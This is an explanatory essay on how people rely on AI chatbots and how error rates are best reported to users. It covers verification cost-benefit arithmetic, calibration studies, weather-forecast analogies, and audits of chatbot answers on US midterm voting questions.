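# Telling people how often an AI system is wrong, and whether it changes how they rely on it

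## What does it mean to rely on an AI system the right amount?

AI chatbots give fluent answers to questions on almost any subject, and some of those answers are wrong. The companies that run them usually admit this in a short standing notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", which applies equally to every answer. Someone who has just asked a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit has to decide whether to act on that particular answer or check it first. Researchers have tested whether general warnings make people more cautious, but being more cautious doesn't by itself help them decide which answers to check. For that, a user needs some idea of how often the system gets such questions wrong, and of how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of checking.

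Two fields of research are relevant to this problem. Specialists in human–computer interaction study when people take an AI system's advice and when they overrule it. Specialists in risk communication, many of them in medicine, study how to explain a rate to someone with no statistical training.

### The basic terms

An *error rate* is the share of a defined set of outputs that are wrong by a defined standard. If a housing lawyer marks a chatbot's answers to 100 questions about tenants' rights and finds 5 of them wrong, the error rate is 5%. That rate applies only to those questions as marked by that lawyer, and harder questions would give a different one. Statisticians call the set of cases a rate is calculated from its *reference class*.

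*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and *reliance* is acting on what it produces. A tenant trusts a chatbot if he thinks it is good on housing law, and relies on it if he withholds rent because of its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. But people tend to rely more on a system when they trust it more. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI assistant and reported their trust in it after each one. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

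Those doctors were making both mistakes that researchers in this field worry about. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong output, as when the tenant withholds rent because of an answer that gets the law wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct output, as when the tenant gives up on a deposit despite a correct answer that the landlord must return it.

*Verification* means checking an output against something else before acting on it, as when the tenant looks up the deposit rule on a government website. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gives cross-referencing other sources, consulting experts and checking cited references as examples. Rereading the answer to see whether it sounds right does not count. Habits vary widely. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted non-AI sources for all six questions and 63 for none.

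Knowing how often a system is wrong differs from knowing when it is wrong, and the field has separate terms for the two. *Model calibration* is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *User calibration* is the match between how often a user thinks the system is right and how often it is. A user who expects about 5 wrong answers in 100 from the housing chatbot is well calibrated, and one who expects 1 in 100 is not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied user calibration by asking people how likely each answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o was to be correct.

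*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A tenant who knows that 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, but has no idea which 5, is well calibrated but cannot discriminate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes an AI system with the same problem. It is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for finding the errors.

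### When does a check pay?

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking.

A user who acts without checking expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c whatever happens, and still loses L if the answer is wrong and the check misses it, which makes an expected loss of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when this sum is smaller than p × L, and that condition simplifies to:

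p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d × L gives a break-even error rate of c ÷ (d × L). Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above that.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the user values their time at $20 an hour, the cost of a check, c, is $1.67.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Loss prevented at a 2% error rate | Loss prevented at a 5% error rate | Break-even error rate |
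|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.08 | $0.20 | 42% |
| $50 | $0.80 | $2.00 | 4.2% |
| $5,000 | $80 | $200 | 0.04% |

If a wrong answer would cost $50, the $1.67 check is worth making when the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, but not when it is wrong 2% of the time. If a wrong answer would cost $5,000, the check is worth making at both error rates, and if it would cost $5, the check isn't worth making at either.

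Published models of AI-assisted work take much the same form. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines the "verification surplus" of a worker who hands a task to an AI system as the chance that the AI fails, times the chance that the worker notices, times what the worker then gains by redoing the task, minus the effort of checking. That gain is smaller when redoing the task takes effort and when the worker might get it wrong too. The paper also separates the worker's loss from the employer's. In its illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, so a worker can rationally skip a check that the employer would want. The same is true of anyone whose mistakes harm someone else.

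The five minutes and the 80% are only illustrative, and some real checks are much quicker. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles, with 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. Each person could check against the full article, three retrieved passages, or an AI-written explanation. Judgements took 46, 33 and 25 seconds, and the average scores imply that people caught about 74%, 81% and 41% of the errors. At $20 an hour, with $50 at stake, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 0.5% for the passages, or about 0.7% for either the full article or the explanation. So at a 2% error rate, half a minute with the right passages is well worth it, even though a five-minute search is not. The explanation was the fastest aid, but its break-even rate was no lower than the full article's because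 people who used it missed more than half the errors.

The same scores imply that people given the retrieved passages rejected about 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people given the full article. The simple rule doesn't count these mistakes. Rejecting a correct answer matters much more when it means ignoring sound medical advice than when it only means asking again.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, suggests that how much work it takes to check a tool's output, more than how often the tool is wrong, may decide whether it is worth deploying. There is some evidence that people take this work into account without calculating it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with mazes and a simulated AI, in which people over-relied on the AI less when its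 explanations were easier to check and when a right answer earned more money. The newer results from Irons and colleagues fit that account only in part, since AI explanations made checking quicker but people caught fewer errors.

### What should learning the true rate change?

If the rule is roughly right, a user who learns the true error rate has reason to change their behavior only if the break-even rate lies between their old estimate and the true rate. In the $50 case, where the break-even rate is 4.2%, a user who thought the error rate was 2% and learns it is 5% should start checking answers. A user who thought it was 1% and learns it is 3% was badly miscalibrated but should keep accepting answers unchecked. With $5,000 at stake, the break-even rate is lower, so a user whose estimate drops from 5% to 2% should keep checking everything.

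When experimenters tell people an error rate and nobody's behaviour changes, the message may have failed, or the participants may have responded sensibly. We can't tell which without knowing the stakes, and in experiments the stakes are often tiny. Srinivasan and Thomason paid a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. Suppose a participant could look an answer up in 25 seconds and valued their time at $12 an hour. The look-up would cost them 8.3 cents, but if it caught 80% of errors, it would earn them at most 8 cents on average, even when the answer was certain to be wrong. People have motives besides the bonus, but a study on such terms is a poor guide to how carefully they would check an AI system's answers on a tax return.

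The sharp threshold depends on treating a check as all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead lets the user choose how long to check. In its worked example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and missing one means losing 600 minutes. Checking is then not worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, to about 4 minutes at 2% and 9 minutes at 5%. In this model, learning the true rate should change how long people check even when it doesn't change whether they check, and an experiment that records only whether they checked would miss the effect.

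In Lijo's model, underestimating a system's error rate is also worse than overestimating it. If the system is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a user who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, counting the errors that the user misses. A user who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes. These figures come from a model of people's behavior, not from observations of people. The paper's only experiment used an AI reviewer, which switched between checking and not checking near the break-even point instead of adjusting gradually.

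The p in the rule is the chance that this particular answer is wrong, and the overall error rate is a substitute for users who have nothing better to go on. Suppose 100 answers contain 5 errors on average, and the user can pick out 20 doubtful answers that each have a 21% chance of being wrong, while the other 80 each have a 1% chance. With $50 at stake in each answer, checking all 100 saves about $33 on net. Checking only the doubtful 20 saves about $135, so in this example a modest ability to spot doubtful answers is worth more than knowing the 5% rate exactly.

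### How do researchers measure appropriate reliance?

Counting how often people follow an AI's recommendations reveals little about whether they rely on it the right amount. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right on 8 of 12 yes-or-no decisions and a person who follows it on 8, a reliance rate of 66.7%. If the person follows the 8 correct recommendations and overrides the 4 wrong ones, their accuracy is 100%. If they follow all 4 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the correct ones, it is 33.3%.

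Many recent experiments therefore record what the person answered alone, what the AI answered, and what the person finally chose. From these they compute two ratios, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which Raees and Papangelis found in nearly half of the experiments they reviewed:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
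- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose a participant starts out wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 14 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 70%. On 10 other questions, the participant starts out right and the AI is wrong. The participant keeps the right answer on 4 of these, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. This participant is fairly good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice. The calculation excludes questions where the participant's first answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong.

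In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also define reliance only over cases where the person and the AI disagree, and split the resulting losses by cause. Some of the loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Telling people an error rate could plausibly reduce the loss from following the AI too often, but it doesn't help them choose when to follow it.

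Most of these measures score people by outcomes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this can penalize a sound policy. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should defer to the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The checking rule can be penalized in the same way. With $50 at stake and a 2% error rate, a user who follows it accepts all 100 answers, about two of them wrong, and is scored as over-relying on every error. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", which look identical in the results.

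A more basic difficulty is that both ratios need a starting answer, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't have one. A tenant who knows nothing about deposits has no answer to keep or change. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments got a starting answer by making participants decide before they saw the AI's advice. Making the tenant guess first may also change how much they rely on the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) lists answering before seeing the advice among the techniques researchers use to reduce over-reliance, and the 2026 review still counts that family of techniques as helpful. Experiments built this way may well find less over-reliance than the same people would show at home.

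Appropriate reliance is harder to assess in conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a chat has no single moment when the user accepts the AI's advice, and that a user may adopt one claim from an answer and disregard another. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral questions may have no correct answer to score against.

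For factual questions, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors to see whether people rely more on the correct answers, and directly recording whether people verify answers. Neither method requires the user to hold a prior opinion. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports how often people hovered over or clicked a chatbot's references, and the rate was below 25% on every system tested. This does not prove that people check too little, because the stakes may not have justified more checking. To find out whether people check the answers that need checking, researchers need to know which answers people checked and which were wrong.

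## How often do people think AI is wrong?

Users have some idea of how reliable a chatbot is before anyone gives them a number, and polls suggest that many are wary in general. Among Americans who ever get news from AI chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, according to Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026). A Pew survey of 3,488 US adults (2026) found that people who use chatbots for health information generally find it useful. But an earlier Pew report, from April 2026, found that such users were more likely to call chatbots convenient than accurate.

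Answers like these are hard to turn into an error rate. "At least sometimes" could describe someone who thinks 1 AI answer in 100 is wrong or someone who thinks 1 in 4 is. These answers also cover only the errors that people noticed, and many people doubt their ability to notice them. In a poll by AP-NORC (2026) and the data organisation USAFacts, only 37% of US adults said it is easy to know whether the information they encounter is true, though the question was about information in general, not just AI. Researchers have to show people particular AI answers to find out what they believe about them.

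### How well do people judge single answers?

In Steyvers and colleagues' study of user calibration, 301 people in the US each rated 40 AI answers, shown with the AI's explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but all three models are now long out of date.

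The researchers also measured each model's confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option compared with the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

They then scored people and models on calibration and discrimination. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If people gave a group of answers an average confidence of 90% and 60% of those answers were right, the gap was 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. To measure discrimination, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than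 a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Answers that were right | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: people | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

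On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors came mostly from overconfidence. Their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is arguably a worse problem. Given one of each, they put more confidence in the right answer only about 6 times in 10, so they would have had little idea which answers to check. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer at least 7 times in 10, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information to readers.

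Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included far more hard questions than usual. The small GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, but 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A participant who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have been right about the larger set but overconfident in the experiment. Question selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 50% on the chosen questions and 51% on the full set.

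In a second experiment, people were most confident when they saw long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". This was true for all three models. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and phrase.

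The same experiment varied how sure the model sounded, and people responded to the wording. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 and their calibration error fell. But the researchers had chosen the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best result from the same data, so the gain might well be smaller in a new test. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted, though someone at home could look it up. When people overruled the model across the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

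### What do people do with a wrong answer when they could say "I don't know"?

People can rate an AI's answer without having to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined what people do when they have access to an AI's answer but are free not to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some had access to answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, and the rest had no AI. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

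In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the model. The second experiment replaced the live model with recorded wrong answers, and the rates were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments also scored the answers. Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% right and those with it got 9.2%. One of these experiments also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those who weren't paid for accuracy, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

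Other participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that were their real chance of being right, they would have gained about 4.7 cents per question. The experiment's reported averages imply that they instead lost about 6.4 cents per question, compared with about 1.3 cents for paid participants without AI.

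Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the same experiment, paid participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions, and unpaid ones on 5.4. Among people with AI, the share of right answers rose from 10% without payment to 17% with it, although the advice was the same. So people evidently had some doubts about the AI and acted on them when a mistake cost money. But in the final experiment, where the AI's answer appeared unrequested, paid participants with AI declined to answer only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without it. Unrequested answers are now common outside the laboratory too. Eddy reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026) that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes.

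These results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use, because the questions were meant to make the AI fail. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That conclusion seems hasty, since participants had no obvious way of knowing that the questions were unusual, and someone who has found chatbots right about most facts has good reason to accept an answer about a film they barely remember. It is more worrying that unpaid participants with AI gave more answers than those without it but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have given up an answer they would have got right alone. The paper doesn't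 show whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

### Why doesn't experience correct people's estimates?

Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day soon has hundreds of answers to judge it by, but many of the errors go unnoticed. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong and the user notices one error in five. To the user, only 1% of the answers appear to be wrong. The chance that they have noticed no errors at all is 82% after 20 answers and 37% after 100. If they noticed every error, those chances would be 36% and less than 1%.

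The errors that people discover are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be in subjects the user already knows or to have consequences the user can trace back to the answer. For example, a tenant who withholds rent on a chatbot's bad advice will find out when the landlord objects, but one who gives up on a deposit because of bad advice may never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by its text, and a chatbot can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. The effect of longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that people take a fuller answer as a sign of knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly suggest that a fluent answer makes people readier to decide that they know enough to respond, but this is conjecture because they didn't vary how fluent the advice was. People may also have stopped saying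 "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, or because having any answer available made a guess feel less risky.

People also judge a system by which mistakes it makes. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) tested this with simulated classifiers that labeled sentences from shoppers' descriptions as being about a laptop or a jacket. A request for "lots of pockets and a hood" is easy to place, while a wish for "a new cheap one" could be about either. Each of the 225 participants saw one classifier's output and estimated its accuracy. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on sentences that were impossible to place. The harder a sentence was for people, the less a mistake on it lowered their estimate. Participants also rated a perfect classifier as less accurate when its sentences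 included difficult and impossible ones. Because the researchers wrote all the outputs by hand, the study's age matters less than it would for a test of real models.

AI systems don't always struggle with the same tasks as people, so judging them by their mistakes on easy tasks can be misleading. Marcoccia and colleagues had planned to use GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to double-check which of their participants' responses amounted to "I don't know". Two of the researchers agreed almost completely when doing this by hand, but both models were so unreliable that the team dropped the plan. Someone who saw those mistakes might stop trusting the models with much harder work that they do well, though a person who had seen only that work would have no reason to expect the mistakes.

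A system's reliability can also change without notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started out 75% or 90% reliable and then, in some conditions, became 5 or 10 percentage points less reliable without warning. Such drops are hard to spot. If an aid drops from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 20 cases rises from two to three, but an aid that hasn't changed will still make three or more errors about a third of the time. Even when people learn after every case whether an aid was right, their estimates of its reliability tend to lag behind the true figure and depend heavily on the latest results.

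### Do people trust AI too much or too little?

Research on older kinds of automation often finds that people trust it too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that users often underestimate how reliable imperfect automated aids are. One possible reason is that people expect a machine to be perfect and so give its errors too much weight.

That may be compatible with the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found. In many experiments on automated aids, participants learn immediately when the aid was wrong, so every error is obvious. Chatbot users see plausible answers and only occasionally discover that one was wrong. If this explanation is right, the same person could trust a chatbot too much on obscure facts, where mistakes go unnoticed, and too little on a task where they once caught it making a silly mistake.

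How often people think a system is wrong depends on how long they have used it and how noticeable its errors are. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, varied both. It evaluated whether people's estimates reflected differences in reliability (sensitivity) separately from whether the estimates were accurate (calibration). For example, someone who thinks a 95% reliable aid is 80% reliable and an 85% reliable one is 60% reliable ranks them correctly but expects far too many errors from each.

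On balance, the evidence suggests that people trust chatbots too much, but it is stronger for their trust in single answers than for their estimates of overall error rates. People trust wrong answers nearly as much as right ones, even though many say in polls that they run into inaccurate information. It is less clear whether they also underestimate how often current chatbots are wrong on everyday questions, because both of the main experiments used questions that were harder for the AI than usual.

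There is less evidence about which groups misjudge AI most. People who think they know a subject don't seem to judge AI's accuracy on it any better, though actual knowledge ought to help. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had a calibration error of 28.9 points, compared with 29.2 for everyone else, and there was no reliable difference in discrimination either. In health, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. That doesn't prove that they trust AI too much, since a chatbot may be better than their alternatives, but they have fewer chances to check an answer with a doctor, so they are probably less likely to discover errors. NORC also found that use had grown most among people aged 45 and over and first-time users, and first-time users have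 little experience on which to base an estimate.

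## Which error rate should users be told?

Few users can learn a chatbot's error rate from experience, so most would have to get it from someone who has counted the errors. A statement such as "this assistant is wrong 5% of the time" leaves out the reference class, so readers have to guess what the 5% is a percentage of. American weather forecasts have included percentages of this kind since 1965, and many people misread them.

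### What does a 30% chance of rain mean?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast refers to. They offered three readings:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists who forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow mean "30% of the days": when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. People in all four European cities most often chose "30% of the time" as the best of the three readings and "30% of the days" as the worst. When the researchers asked people to explain the forecast in their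 own words, several thought it meant that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

Most people could correctly restate a 30% chance of rain as 3 in 10, or as odds of 7 to 3 against, but they disagreed about what the 30% referred to. Rain is certain if it means 30% of the region or the time, but it may not rain at all if it means 30% of days.

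People who had lived with rain percentages for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the meteorologists' reading (a correlation of 0.2). Begley describes a later study of 450 college students by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and colleagues. Joslyn says only about half the population knows what the forecast means.

For rain, the confusion may do little harm. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who chose the "days" reading, 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* cites research suggesting that non-experts can use probability forecasts effectively. One likely reason is that people see the next day's weather, so they can learn that a 30% forecast usually means a dry walk without learning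 the definition. Chatbot users rarely get this kind of feedback.

A medical example from Gigerenzer and colleagues is closer to the chatbot user's position. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem on Prozac. Many took this to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every 10 patients have such problems, people seemed less anxious about taking the drug.

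The statement "This assistant is wrong 5% of the time" can be misread in the same way. One user might take it to mean that 5 answers in 100 contain a mistake. Another might think that 5% of every answer is wrong, and so expect small mistakes in every answer but no answer that is entirely wrong. A third might think that the assistant fails on 5% of subjects, and stop checking once it has correctly answered a few questions on their own subject.

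Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that names the reference class and rules out the wrong readings. For a chatbot, it might begin, "Out of every 100 answers to health questions typed in English, 5 contain a mistake." Whoever writes such a sentence must first decide what to count.

### Errors per claim or errors per answer?

Most chatbot answers contain several claims, any of which could be wrong. Suppose that 2% of claims are wrong and that errors are independent, so one error in an answer doesn't make another more likely. The chance that every claim in a 20-claim answer is right is 0.98^20, or 67%, so 33% of such answers contain at least one error. The share with at least one error is 10% for 5-claim answers and 64% for 50-claim answers. A company could truthfully describe the same system as wrong 2% of the time or 33% of the time.

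Real errors probably cluster. A chatbot that confuses one state's voting rules with another's may get the deadline, the form and the identity requirement wrong in the same answer. If each answer contains 20 claims and 2% of claims are wrong, there are 0.4 errors per answer on average. The share of answers with at least one error is 40% if no answer has more than one, 10% if errors always come in fours, and 2% if every answer is either completely right or completely wrong.

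Whether errors cluster also affects how users should check an answer. If errors tend to occur together, looking up one or two claims is a good test of the whole answer, but if they are independent, finding that one claim is right gives no evidence about the others.

OpenAI has published both per-claim and per-response error rates for some models. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the company's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which newer models have since replaced, found that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If errors were independent, these rates would match responses of about seven claims each. Many chatbot responses contain more claims than that, so either the errors were clustered in certain responses or some were too minor to count as major.

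Neither rate accounts well for omissions. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe a *Washington Post* test in which six popular chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, which would count as a wrong claim. But 48% of the time, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. These omissions wouldn't affect a per-claim rate, because the chatbots made no claim about the district.

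For short answers, the per-answer rate is usually more useful, because people decide whether to act on an answer as a whole. It is less useful for something as long as a voter guide. Nearly every guide may contain some mistake, and a reader who hears that 95% of guides have errors still doesn't know whether to expect one error or thirty.

### What did "14% wrong" mean before the midterms?

The day before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The main figures came from a statement by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Gardner (2026), titled *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers working for the nonprofit took questions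 word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact.

That average is a poor guide to any one product. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If the researchers collected the same number of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7%. A user told "14%" would have underestimated Claude's error rate in the test by more than half and overestimated ChatGPT's.

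The nonprofit also found that 5.9% of the logistics answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. This is the better figure for deciding whether to check, because only these errors can make someone lose their vote. At that rate, the $1.67 check from earlier, which catches 80% of errors, is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than about $35 to avoid losing their vote. Using 13.9% instead would lower that threshold to about $15, but it would count every harmless mistake as a lost vote.

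Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed whether the results applied to its app. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, the company pointed out that the researchers had collected some answers through its API, which programmers use to send questions to a model from their own software. Some of the app's safeguards may not apply there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

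Anthropic's objection is a reason to doubt that the one-in-three rate holds for the app, but it isn't evidence that the app does better. The nonprofit's comparison is some evidence that the app does no better, though it was internal and outsiders can't easily judge how thorough it was.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also found a similar gap between the two companies' models. It tested six models in June on 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 64% of the time. The implied failure rates of 11% and 36% are very close to the nonprofit's one in ten and one in three, but partly by coincidence, because this audit also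 counted incomplete answers as failures. It tested both of these models through APIs, so its results can't settle the dispute about the app.

They did switch on web search, another choice that affects the error rate. Even then, a model may answer without searching. When Anthropic (2026) tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. An error rate measured with search available therefore covers both answers based on current web pages and answers based on what the model learned in training.

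The products were also changing during the campaign. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by October 20, ChatGPT was getting registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. An error rate measured in June might not apply to the version of ChatGPT that people used on Election Day.

Across all six models, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. The gap varied by model. Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish, while GPT-5.5 dropped only from 89% to 82%. A Spanish speaker who saw only the English results would be slightly too confident in GPT-5.5 and far too confident in Muse Spark.

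### Do refusals count?

The nonprofit found that 32% of AI products' answers to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead voters, but it doesn't help them vote either. If researchers include refusals in the total number of answers, a company can lower its product's error rate by making it refuse more often.

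How refusals are counted can greatly change an error rate. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. GPT-5.5 got 37% of all the questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't get right, and declined the other 6%. Of the questions it answered, it got 39% wrong.

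The 39% figure is the most useful to someone who has just received an answer, because they already know the system didn't refuse. For someone choosing between systems, the refusal rate matters too. But all these figures come from a difficult test, and a model may do far better on the questions people usually ask.

### Where do the test questions come from?

Developers sometimes deliberately test models on hard questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's latest factuality test, which used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns against treating the rates as estimates for ordinary use, where it expects errors to be much rarer.

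Even the comparison between models may be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of the flagged conversations came from that model, OpenAI tested it on questions it was already known to get wrong. The test also leaves out errors that users never noticed, which are the ones they most need to be told about.

OpenAI's health results can't easily be turned into an error rate either. The company marks answers against lists of criteria, so an answer can lose points for leaving out something useful even if everything in it is true. It also adjusts the scores for length. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 36.6 out of 100 on the hard version of a test called HealthBench and 95.5 on the "consensus" version. These scores don't mean that the model gives wrong health advice 63% or 4.5% of the time.

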